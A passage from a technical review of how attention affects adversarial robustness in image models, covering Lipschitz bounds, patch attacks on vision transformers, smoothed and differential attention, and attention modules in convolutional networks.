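where *a* is the product of the query and key weights, and the value map leaves tokens unchanged. For three tokens at −*r*, 0 and *r*, with *a* = 1, the rate is 1 when *r* is 1, about 67 when *r* is 10 and about 6,667 when *r* is 100. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster their scores separate as the middle one moves. Since the variance has no upper limit, neither does the rate. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not help.

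Fully connected and convolutional networks with common activation functions do have a finite Lipschitz constant, because multiplying the norms of their weight matrices gives an upper bound. That bound can be far too large to guarantee anything useful, so a finite constant doesn't prove that a network is robust.

Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention with a finite constant. It replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance between query and key:

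$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i^T W^Q - x_j^T W^K\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad W^Q = W^K$$

Because queries and keys share one matrix, every token is at distance zero from itself and always gives itself the highest possible score. The weight on a distant token shrinks exponentially with its squared distance, faster than the token's value grows. In the example with *r* = 10, the middle token would give almost all its weight to itself. With separate matrices for queries and keys, the constant is no longer finite.

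The upper bound for this L2 attention still grows with the number of tokens, roughly as log *N* in the ℓ∞ norm and √*N* log *N* in the ℓ2 norm. Kim and colleagues used it to build invertible networks and tried it on character-level language modelling. Their results therefore show that the layer is smoother in the worst case, but not that a classifier using it resists attacks better.

### Bounded inputs, sequence length and normalisation

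Tokens in a trained transformer can't grow without limit, because pixels have a fixed range and the network normalises tokens before attention. Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, so the practical question is how large it is. For *n* tokens of length at most *R*, Castin and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|M\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

where *W_V* is the value matrix and ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound grows with the square of *R* and with the square root of the sequence length.

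The √*n* comes from many tokens attending to the same one. Suppose all *n* tokens give their full weight to token *j*, and the value map leaves tokens unchanged. Moving token *j* by some distance then moves all *n* outputs by that distance, so the output as a whole moves √*n* times as far. For a vision transformer with 196 patches and a class token, that is a factor of about 14. At the other extreme, a sequence of identical tokens has a local Lipschitz constant of 1, however long it is. (The local constant is the largest ratio near one particular input.)

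Castin and colleagues measured local constants on text from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset, using sequences of up to 100 tokens. In two early language models, BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, the constants grew at about *n*^(1/4). At this rate, making a sequence 16 times as long doubles the sensitivity, whereas the worst-case rate of √*n* would quadruple it. Growth did reach √*n* on token sequences that the researchers built to make attention as unstable as they could. In pre-trained GPT-2, growth sometimes exceeded √*n* even on ordinary text, apparently because the model's normalised tokens were larger in longer sequences.

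They also found that worst-case growth with *R* is rare. If every token has a single highest-scoring partner, scaling up all the tokens eventually moves all the softmax weight onto that partner. The second sum in the formula then vanishes, and the constant settles at no more than ‖*W_V*‖√*n*. Kim and colleagues' proof relies on an exact tie that remains under scaling.

Layer normalisation subtracts a token's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. After this step, *R* depends on the learned parameters but not on the input. This rules out the unlimited growth in Kim and colleagues' proof, but attention can still be sensitive because training can enlarge the learned scale or the query-key matrix. In RMSNorm, a simpler variant, the scale can be absorbed into the query, key and value matrices without changing the output. Normalisation can also amplify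 a change to the token when it divides by a small standard deviation.

Training enlarges the query-key matrix in practice. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured the largest factor by which the product of the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this factor was 0.80 at random initialisation, but 61 in a trained vision transformer (ViT-B) and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same design but was trained with a different recipe. In the sixth layer, the trained models' factors were lower, at 4.8 and 29.

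Robustness depends on the network's margin as well as its sensitivity. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score, and a change to an image causes an error only if it eliminates that gap. A network that is twice as sensitive but has twice the margin can be just as hard to fool, so claims about robustness need tests with adversarial attacks as well as Lipschitz constants.

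### Patch attacks

Patch attacks are a natural way to test whether one token can dominate a transformer's attention. The attacker can change only the pixels in a small square, but can change them however they like. A 16 by 16 pixel square covers exactly one token, about 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared DeiT-small with ResNet-50, which has a similar size and clean accuracy. They trained both networks on ImageNet with identical settings. They then perturbed patches of images that both networks had classified correctly and measured the share that each got wrong.

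| Patches changed, out of 196 | DeiT-small errors | ResNet-50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 96, natural corruption | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| 196, natural corruption | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2, adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 4, adversarial | 100% | 87.2% |

The transformer was more robust to natural corruption such as noise or blur, but a single adversarial patch fooled it twice as often. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which their visualisations show is low on naturally corrupted patches and high on adversarial ones. A finished adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small only 0.27% of the time when they moved it sideways by one pixel, but 8.43% of the time when they moved it by 16 pixels, so that it again covered exactly one token.

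A vision transformer both cuts images into patches and uses attention, so either could make it vulnerable to adversarial patches. Gu and colleagues therefore tested MLP-Mixer, which also cuts images into patches but has no attention. One adversarial patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Both results suggest that global attention is the cause, although these architectures also differ in other ways.

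Lovisotto and colleagues studied why ordinary attacks might miss this weakness. In a typical attention layer, the gradient through the attention weights was about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so PGD treats the attention weights as almost constant. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a loss term that raises the patch's scores directly, before softmax flattens the gradient. It does so across all heads and layers at once, with most emphasis on those where the scores are already highest.

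They also studied a simplified attention layer in which the attacker controls one token and must capture at least 99% of the attention of nearly all queries. The attack needed smaller changes when the query and key weights were larger, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the mean of the inputs was further from zero. When the mean is not zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another. The attacker can then move a single key towards the queries, making it the best match for nearly all of them.

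On 1,000 ImageNet images with a patch in the top-left corner, 250 steps of PGD reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5%. Adding the term for the class token's attention reduced it to 2.6%. DeiT-B's accuracy was 36.0% under plain PGD and 33.7% with the attention term, but adding momentum to plain PGD lowered it to 16.8%. The original attack was therefore weak on DeiT-B more because of the optimiser than because of attention. ResNet-50's accuracy was still 49.0% under PGD with momentum, but the corner position favours it. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre fool ResNets more often, while DeiT is about equally vulnerable everywhere.

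The clearest evidence that redirected attention can cause errors comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds convolutional features into a transformer. In one version, a 64 by 64 patch optimised with the ordinary loss reduced average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 54.4 to 31.8. A patch optimised only to attract attention in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output, reduced it to 2.1. But with a smaller backbone and a 48 by 48 patch, attracting attention was no more effective than using the ordinary loss.

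### How stronger attacks changed the comparison

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, let the attacker choose where to put the patch. Their attack runs 20 steps at each possible position, whether aligned with the token grid or centred where four tokens meet. It then keeps the most promising fifth of the positions of each type and optimises the patches there for 480 more steps.

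Robust accuracy fell to 0.0% for DeiT-S (DeiT-small) and 1.2% for ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues had earlier reported 6.25% and 24.00%, on different test images. The convolutional network's lead therefore shrank from almost 18 points to about 1 point. XCiT-S, a transformer variant that also contains convolutions, did best with 4.1%, so a transformer-like design is not always more vulnerable.

These results remove much of the reported difference, but they don't establish that the architectures are equally sensitive. When both accuracies are close to zero, the test can't show which architecture is more sensitive. Gu and colleagues' attacker had to use a given patch position, and the difference they found may be real for attackers with that limitation. Attack strength matters in that setting too. Croce and Hein reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 0% with a patch fixed in the top-left corner, without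 any term aimed at attention, where Lovisotto and colleagues had reported 13.1%. ResNet-50's 49.0% in the same corner could also be too high.

The ranking also changed when Croce and Hein tested networks that others had adversarially trained against small ℓ∞ changes, but not against patches. Under the patch attack, DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy, XCiT-S 18.7% and ResNet-50 14.5%. A weakness that transformers show after ordinary training therefore need not persist after adversarial training.

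### Smoothing the attention weights

Gu and colleagues proposed smoothed attention as a remedy. It divides every score by a temperature *T* greater than 1 before the softmax, which makes it harder for one token to get most of the attention weight. Suppose an adversarial patch scores 10 points above 196 equally scored tokens. The patch gets 99% of the attention weight with ordinary softmax, but 43% with *T* = 2.

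Smoothing can still make attention more sensitive to small changes. In the two-token case with a gap of 4, the slope of the attention weight is about 0.018. With *T* = 2, the effective gap is 2 and the slope is about 0.052, almost three times as steep. Smoothed attention is therefore better suited to large changes in a few tokens than to tiny changes across the whole image.

In Gu and colleagues' tests, smoothing made DeiT more robust to patches at several temperatures, with little loss of clean accuracy. It barely helped Swin, as one would expect if local windows already prevent a single patch from dominating. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain on DeiT, because smoothing divides the scores, and Jain and Dutta used the same kind of rescaling to restore gradients to their attack. A harder test would optimise the patch's scores directly, as Attention-Fool does, because an attacker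 who can raise a score by 20 instead of 10 cancels the effect of *T* = 2.

### Differential attention

Differential attention changes the weights in a different way, by subtracting one attention map from another. Ye and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to help transformers ignore irrelevant context. Each head computes two maps, *A*₁ and *A*₂, with separate queries and keys but shared values, and outputs

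$$(A_1 - \lambda A_2)V$$

The number λ is learned and usually starts at 0.8. When both maps attend to the same thing, their attention to it partly cancels, much as noise-cancelling headphones remove a sound by adding its opposite. One might expect adversarial noise to cancel too.

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that subtraction can have the opposite effect. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to the input, and let θ be the angle between them. The gradient of the combined map is *g*₁ − λ*g*₂, so

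$$\|g_1 - \lambda g_2\|^2 = \|g_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|g_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\|g_1\|\|g_2\|\cos\theta$$

If the two gradients have equal norms and λ is 0.8, the norm of the combined gradient is √(1.64 − 1.6 cos θ) times the norm of either one. This factor is 0.2 when the gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1), 1.28 when they are at right angles (cos θ = 0) and 1.8 when they are opposed (cos θ = −1). If a change moves both maps alike, its effects mostly cancel, but if it raises *A*₁ and lowers *A*₂, they add up. With these values, amplification occurs whenever cos θ is below 0.4, so the gradients don't have to be opposed.

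Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposed gradients, because subtracting *A*₂ from *A*₁ sharpens attention best where *A*₁ is high and *A*₂ is low. They often found negative cosines between the gradients in their trained models, and in single-layer models most of the cosines were negative.

The identity is exact, but it compares differential attention with one of its own maps. A separately trained standard transformer may have larger or smaller gradients than *A*₁. If the gradient of *A*₁ were half that of standard attention, differential attention would have only 0.9 times the standard sensitivity, even with fully opposed maps. Takahashi and colleagues also derive a limit on the ratio of the two models' Lipschitz constants by dividing one upper bound by another. This isn't valid, because two numbers that are at most 8 and at most 4 can have a ratio well above 2. The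 case for greater fragility therefore depends on the experiments.

The experiments compared small standard transformers (ViT) with differential ones (DiffViT), both trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also compared pre-trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with pre-trained DiffCLIP, its differential counterpart. None of these models had adversarial training. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's prediction.

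Attacks succeeded more often on single-layer DiffViT than on ViT on both datasets, whether they made small changes to the whole image or used patches. DiffCLIP was also more vulnerable than CLIP on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. On ImageNet, DiffCLIP was only slightly more vulnerable to whole-image changes, and the two models were similarly vulnerable to patches. Restarting PGD from three random points raised the success rates, but DiffCLIP's rate was still at least as high as CLIP's at every budget.

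On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Takahashi and colleagues used models with four layers. The table gives attack success rates under PGD.

| Attack | DiffViT | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ε = 0.5/255 | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| Whole image, ε = 1/255 | 28.2% | 23.1% |
| Whole image, ε = 2/255 | 38.7% | 38.6% |
| Whole image, ε = 4/255 | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Patch, 2 by 2 pixels | 18.3% | 15.0% |
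| Patch, 4 by 4 pixels | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| Patch, 8 by 8 pixels | 64.7% | 61.4% |

Differential attention lowers robustness by about 5 points at the smallest perturbation budgets. The difference disappears at 2/255 and slightly reverses at 4/255. Gradients describe small changes to the input best, so it makes sense that an effect predicted from gradients is clearest at the smallest budgets.

Changing λ gave a much less regular result. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, the attack success rate for single-layer DiffViT was 40.7% when λ started at 0.5, 85.0% at 0.8 and 41.6% at 0.95. For opposed gradients of fixed size, the identity predicts that sensitivity rises steadily with λ, and only from 1.5 to 1.8 between the first two settings. The success rate instead doubled between those settings, then fell by half at the third. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction reduces the vulnerability.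 The starting value of λ must also change what the model learns, including the size and direction of the gradients.

### Does depth make differential attention more robust?

Takahashi and colleagues also claim that differential attention becomes the more robust design in deep networks. They assume that each layer cancels part of the disturbance, leaving a fraction α of it. If L_DA and L_base are the average Lipschitz constants per layer of the differential and standard models, a change of size ‖ξ‖ grows over *D* layers to at most

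$$(\alpha L_{\text{DA}})^D\|\xi\| \quad\text{and}\quad (L_{\text{base}})^D\|\xi\|$$

They infer that differential attention is more fragile below a crossover depth and more robust above it. But both expressions are upper bounds, so comparing them can't establish which model is more robust. One model may have a bound of 10 and an actual change of 1, while the other has a bound of 5 and an actual change of 4.

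The argument does not establish a crossover even for the bounds. If α and the two constants stay the same as layers are added, the model with the smaller base has the smaller bound at every depth. The bounds can cross only if these averages change with depth, and the argument includes no reason for them to change in the required direction.

The measurements partly support the claim. On CIFAR at ε = 1/255, the attack success rate of DiffViT fell as layers were added, until it was lower than ViT's. At 4/255, the attack succeeded against both models most of the time. But on Tiny ImageNet, the four-layer DiffViT was still 5 points more vulnerable than ViT at 1/255, so any crossover depends on the dataset as well as the depth.

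Adversarial training reduces DiffViT's vulnerability. Training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255 lowered the attack success rate at that budget from 85.0% to 43.0%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 73.8%. Takahashi and colleagues did not train a standard ViT in the same way, so we can't tell from these figures whether differential attention benefits more or less from adversarial training than standard attention does.

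## Do attention modules make convolutional networks more robust?

Attention modules let a convolutional network turn some features up and others down for each image. The hope is that, during adversarial training, a module will learn to favour features that an attacker can hardly change. If the module multiplies a feature *u* by a gate *s*, a small change to the image alters the product by about

$$\delta(su) \approx s\,\delta u + u\,\delta s$$

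Attention could improve robustness by giving unstable features small gates, which shrinks the first term. The second term is the risk, because the attacker can change the gate too. Suppose an attack raises a feature from 1 to 1.5. With a fixed gate of 0.2, the output rises by only 0.1. If the attack also raises the gate from 0.2 to 0.6, the output rises by 0.7, more than the 0.5 it would rise with no gate.

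Only experiments can show which effect is larger in a trained network. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2022, and the two earliest predate AutoAttack.

### Weighting positions in the image

Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on adversarially trained networks. Their module takes the features *l_n* at each position *n* in the last block, along with a summary *g* of the whole image. A small network *f* scores how well the two match, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

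$$w_n = \frac{\exp f(l_n, g)}{\sum_m \exp f(l_m, g)}, \qquad h = \sum_n w_n\, l_n$$

The classifier then uses *h* instead of *g*. Liu and JaJa reason that the positions that match *g* should be most closely tied to the label, and that such features are harder for an attacker to change.

All the networks were trained against five-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The C&W attack in the table optimizes the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy.

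| Network and dataset | Test | No attention | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| | PGD, 200 steps | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| | C&W, 100 steps | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| Three times wider, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| | PGD, 200 steps | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| | C&W, 100 steps | 38.7% | 40.3% |
| Narrow, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 52.7% | 53.7% |
| | PGD, 200 steps | 19.4% | 20.5% |
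| | C&W, 100 steps | 18.6% | 19.3% |

Attention raised both clean and robust accuracy, whereas making a network more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. The gains are small, at 0.3 to 2.1 points, but all nine differences are positive, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. However, the attention networks also had an extra convolution, because Liu and JaJa computed *g* with a convolution between two max-pooling layers instead of the usual average pooling.

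Liu and JaJa got better results by training the network directly for stable features, using a penalty on the distance between its features for a clean image and for the adversarial version. On the narrow CIFAR-10 network, the penalty alone raised accuracy under 200-step PGD to 43.7%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding attention brought robust accuracy to 44.5%.

When the 64 positions in each image were ranked by how far an attack moved their features, the most stable positions had the largest average weights, on both training and test images. This is what we would expect if attention favours stable features, but the cause could also run the other way. An unstable feature does more damage to *h* at a position with a large weight, so adversarial training would stabilise the features there most. Attention would then determine where features become stable, rather than select features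 that were already stable. Comparison with a network that has the same extra convolution but equal weights at every position would show how much the weighting contributes.

The wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower white-box robust accuracy. Liu and JaJa attribute this drop in robustness to overfitting and suggest early stopping could solve it. Rice and colleagues' later work makes this plausible, but Liu and JaJa did not report robust training accuracy or earlier checkpoints, which would have tested it. Tripling the width lowered accuracy under 200-step PGD by 1.4 points without attention and 1.8 points with it, so attention did not prevent the drop.

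### Looking at the image several times

A much larger gain came from a network that applies attention repeatedly. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) fed the output of a 152-layer convolutional network (ResNet-152) into a recurrent network. At each step, the recurrent network computes four queries from its internal state. Each query attends over a 28 by 28 grid of image features to produce a weighted average, and the four averages are used to update the state. The final state determines the predicted class.

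The networks were trained on ImageNet with a large perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested with targeted PGD, in which the attacker must make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.7% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| 2 attention steps | 72.3% | 40.1% | 34.0% |
| 4 attention steps | 72.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| 8 attention steps | 72.1% | 42.6% | 38.5% |
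| 16 attention steps | 72.5% | 44.2% | 38.7% |

Every attention step uses the same weights, so extra steps add computation but no parameters. Comparing different numbers of steps is therefore more informative than the comparison with ResNet-152. Going from two steps to four added 4.0 points under the longer attack, but going from four to sixteen added only 0.7. The share of images that the attacker pushed into the chosen class even rose, from 47.5% to 48.2%.

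The 4.5-point gain from ResNet-152 to two attention steps is harder to interpret. Zoran and colleagues also enlarged the convolutional network's output grid from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28, used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, and added the recurrent network. Without a ResNet-152 that shares these changes, we can't tell how much of the gain came from attention.

The attention model's advantage persisted in several stronger tests. After both models were trained against 30-step PGD, the 16-step attention model had 46.1% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD, compared with 36.2% for ResNet-152. Replacing PGD's sign-based updates with the Adam optimiser lowered these figures to 36.8% and 26.4%, so the PGD results had overstated the robustness of both models by about 10 points. An attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the image was weaker than PGD against both models, so there was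 no obvious gradient masking. Zoran and colleagues acknowledge that PGD may not be the best attack on a sequential model.

Targeted attacks are also easier to resist than untargeted ones, where any wrong class counts as a success. Under untargeted attacks with a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy was 46.8% for the attention model and 39.7% for ResNet-152. At 16/255, accuracy fell to 9.8% for the attention model and 6.3% for ResNet-152.

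Visualisations of one successful attack show that it drew some of the queries away from the main object towards background branches that slightly resembled a bloodhound, the attacker's chosen class. Adversarial training had therefore not stopped the attacker from redirecting attention.

### Suppressing unreliable channels

Other modules try to turn down whole channels. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) gives a reason to try this. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, adversarial images still over-activated many channels that counted as evidence against the correct class, roughly 150 of the 512 in the last block.

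An earlier module, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), already adjusted channels according to their importance. It uses auxiliary classifiers, which predict the class partway through the network. Yan tested it with an attack on a mixture of losses:

$$\ell_\beta = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\ell_{\text{final}} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,\ell_{\text{early}}$$

Here ℓ_final is the loss on the network's final prediction, and ℓ_early is the average loss on the early predictions. The attacker can choose any β, including zero (only the final prediction matters) and infinity (only the early ones matter), or can target a single early prediction.

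Yan's own module, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), also makes early predictions. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 with each module on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Without a module, the network's accuracy was 46.6%.

| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.5% | 52.6% |
| Final and early predictions, β = 2 | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| First early prediction only | 45.3% | 55.0% |

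CAS seemed to make the network almost immune to an attack on the final prediction. Its accuracy under this attack was higher than its 86.7% on clean images, so the attack was correcting some of the network's mistakes. But an attack on the first early prediction, which comes from the component that was supposed to provide the defence, removed the whole advantage and left the network 1.3 points less robust than the one without a module.

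CIFS calculates how much raising each channel would raise the early classifier's two highest logits, *p*_(1) and *p*_(2). Softmax turns these relevances into multipliers:

$$r_c = \frac{\partial\,(p_{(1)} + p_{(2)})}{\partial \delta_c}, \qquad m_c = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}$$

Here δ_c is a uniform shift of channel *c*, and *m_c* multiplies that channel. The second logit matters because an attack often changes the top-ranked class while leaving the correct class second. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, the correct class came first for 46.6% of images but was in the top two for 71.7%. A version of CIFS that used only the top-ranked class had 47.2% accuracy, and any attack that made the early prediction wrong also made the final one wrong. With the top two classes, later layers could correct some early mistakes, and accuracy was 51.2% under the worst choice of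 β.

This is either a gain in robustness or only a reduction in overfitting, depending on the checkpoint. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD for ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, a wider and deeper network.

| Network | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.5% | 44.7% | 4.8 |
| ResNet-18 with CIFS | 49.8% | 48.7% | 1.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.2% | 47.1% | 7.1 |
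| WRN-28-10 with CIFS | 52.0% | 51.5% | 0.5 |

(The thesis also gives 48.74% for the last figure in that column. That is the ResNet-18 result, and only 51.5% fits its claim of a lead of more than 4 points.)

CIFS almost eliminated the best-to-last drop, but it barely raised ResNet-18's peak and lowered WRN-28-10's by about 2 points. The plain WRN-28-10 is therefore the better choice with early stopping. Yan suggests that suppressing redundant channels reduces the network's capacity, which would explain both the lower peak and the smaller drop.

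The timing of the peak fits this account. Robust accuracy peaked around epoch 75 in the plain ResNet-18 and around epoch 90 with CIFS. The learning rate dropped tenfold at each of these epochs. The plain network began to overfit after the first drop, whereas the CIFS network kept most of its robustness even after the second.

The benefit also depends on the training method. With TRADES instead of plain PGD training, CIFS lowered ResNet-18's final accuracy under 100-step PGD from 48.8% to 43.7%. With friendly adversarial training, which makes the training examples gradually harder, CIFS raised accuracy from 45.4% to 49.5%. After plain PGD training, CIFS had a smaller lead, 46.2% to 44.0%, under a partial version of AutoAttack that used two of its four attacks and 2,000 images.

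### Networks without adversarial training

Agrawal and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks and found that adding CBAM, the attention module of Woo and colleagues, made ResNet-50 less robust to FGSM on CIFAR-10 but more robust on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, CBAM lowered accuracy under attack from 42.42% to 17.59% at a perturbation budget of 0.05, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They suggest that attention may help when there are many classes. But CIFAR-100 is the only one of the three datasets with more than ten classes, so any other peculiarity of that dataset, or of the networks trained on it, would explain the result equally well.

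The attack also seems to have been unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the network with CBAM rose from 0.37% at a budget of 0.05 to 6.85% at 0.3. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. At 0.3, the single large FGSM step missed harmful changes closer to the original image.

The perturbation budgets were large. The smallest, 0.05, is about 1.6 times the usual 8/255, and the PGD tests used 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of PGD reduced both networks to zero accuracy, so this test doesn't show which is more robust. On CIFAR-100, the network with CBAM kept 2.8% accuracy after twenty steps, while the other fell to zero.

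The CIFAR-10 ranking reversed when the adversarial images were made on a different network. Agrawal and colleagues crafted FGSM images on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and tested them on both versions of ResNet-50. At a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 25.6% without CBAM and 28.1% with it. Much of the white-box difference may therefore reflect how well FGSM works on each network's gradients.

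We would learn little about adversarial training even from a perfect attack on these undefended networks. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including features an attacker can easily change, so it does not train a module to avoid them. Adversarial training changes both the features and the gates. An undefended network has hardly any robustness even on its training images, so it has almost none to lose through overfitting.

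### Newer comparisons of modules

Squeeze-and-excitation, which gates only channels, gives contradictory results even in adversarially trained networks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that the plain block reduced robustness on CIFAR-10, so it proposes a version with an extra skip connection around the block. *Robust Principles* (2023) reports that the plain block markedly raised both the clean and PGD accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

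*Robust Principles* suggests that the reduction ratio *r* explains the conflict. The block's first small layer compresses *C* channels into *C*/*r* numbers, and its second expands them again. Robust accuracy fell as *r* rose, and for *r* above 32 it was lower than without the block. But at a given position in the network, a smaller *r* also means more parameters, so the higher accuracy could come from greater capacity rather than better gating. The robustness gain on ImageNet was also measured with PGD, so some of it might disappear under AutoAttack.

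Another way to test a module is to switch it off in a trained network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does this with a module that rescales activations. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was less robust with the module switched off than with it set to attenuate. But the rest of the network had adapted to the module during training, so the result doesn't show that a network trained without it would be less robust.

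Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, measured how disruptive such a switch can be in ordinarily trained networks. They used SimAM, which computes its gates with a fixed formula and has no trainable parameters. Bypassing one SimAM module in the first stage of a ResNet-18 turned 36% of the later units on or off, compared with 8% for a module in the last stage.

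Input-dependent processing may also help without attention. *Robust Experts* (2025) studied layers in which a small gating network sends each input to a few of several parallel subnetworks. Adversarial training improved robustness more in ResNets with these layers than in ordinary ones, particularly in ResNet-50. However, the parallel subnetworks also add capacity, so here too the gain may not come from input-dependent processing.

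The mixed results support the claims that some attention modules improve some adversarially trained networks, typically by a few points, and that channel suppression can reduce robust overfitting without raising peak robustness. They don't support a general rule that attention makes convolutional networks more or less robust. SimAM would allow a cleaner test because it adds gating without adding parameters. In Puhan and Priya's ordinarily trained ResNet-50, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.0% to 79.1%, while CBAM, which adds parameters, reached 77.8%. Training the same networks adversarially, and testing the best and last checkpoints with AutoAttack and an attack on the gates, would show whether gating alone also improves robustness.

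## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks after adversarial training?

A vision transformer uses attention throughout, so comparing it with a convolutional network tests attention on a larger scale than adding an attention module does. But the two also differ in how they divide the image, which activation functions and normalisation they use, and how engineers train them. The earliest claims that transformers were more robust were based on networks without adversarial training. With adversarial training, transformers and convolutional networks of similar size can be about equally robust to the attack used in training, though some transformers resist other kinds of attack much better. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and concerns fairly small networks.

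### Undefended networks and tiny budgets

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested publicly available ImageNet networks that had no adversarial training. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. At a budget of 0.01, still below the usual 4/255 (about 0.016) for ImageNet, every network's accuracy fell to 0.1% or less.

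| Network | Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 77.6% | 48.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 79.2% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Patches without attention | 73.8% | 34.5% |
| SEResNet50 | Convolution with squeeze-and-excitation | 75.7% | 21.6% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | Transformer after token merging | 82.2% | 20.8% |
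| ConvNeXt-S | Modern convolution | 82.7% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolution | 77.6% | 13.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Transformer after token merging | 80.1% | 12.9% |
| Swin-S/4 | Transformer with local windows | 81.8% | 7.9% |

Shao and colleagues suggest that a larger share of transformer blocks makes a mixed network more robust. Their main example is T2T-ViT, which repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before the transformer blocks begin. Its robust accuracy was 12.9% with 14 blocks and 20.8% with 24. But the larger version also has longer token vectors (512 numbers instead of 384) and almost three times as many parameters (64 million instead of 22 million), so the gain may not come from the extra blocks. In pure transformers, more blocks did not reliably help. ViT-S, with 8 blocks, was more robust than both ViT-B with 12 and ViT-L with 24.

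Attention does not easily explain two of the results in the table. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, was more robust than every convolutional network, and Swin-S, which uses attention throughout, was less robust than most of them.

Another explanation is that convolutional networks depend more on fine detail, such as edges and thin lines. To test this, Shao and colleagues split PGD perturbations into coarse and fine patterns (low and high frequencies) and added only one kind to each image. At a budget of 0.01, the fine patterns alone reduced ResNet50-32x4d to 3.3% accuracy but left ViT-B/16 at 33.4%. The coarse patterns alone left them at 59.0% and 55.8% respectively, so the transformer's advantage appeared only with fine patterns. Because the perturbations were filtered after the attack, the test shows which part of each one lowered accuracy, but an attacker who optimised within one band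 of frequencies might do better.

T2T-ViT-24 kept only 8.2% under the same fine patterns, despite having twice as many transformer blocks as ViT-B/16. The early layers seem to matter a great deal here. If they pick up fine detail that an attacker can change, later attention doesn't remove the weakness.

Shao and colleagues also certified robustness with denoised randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to an image many times, cleans each copy with a separate denoising network, and uses the classifier's votes to prove, with high probability, that no small ℓ2 change can alter the result. At a radius of 0.2, certified accuracy was 54.5% for ViT-S/16 and 41.0% for ResNet50. Gradient masking can't affect these certificates, but the denoiser can, and it worked less well with the ResNet. Even without an attack, accuracy on noisy images after denoising was 64.8% for ViT-S/16 and 47.8%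 for ResNet50.

### Matching size and training

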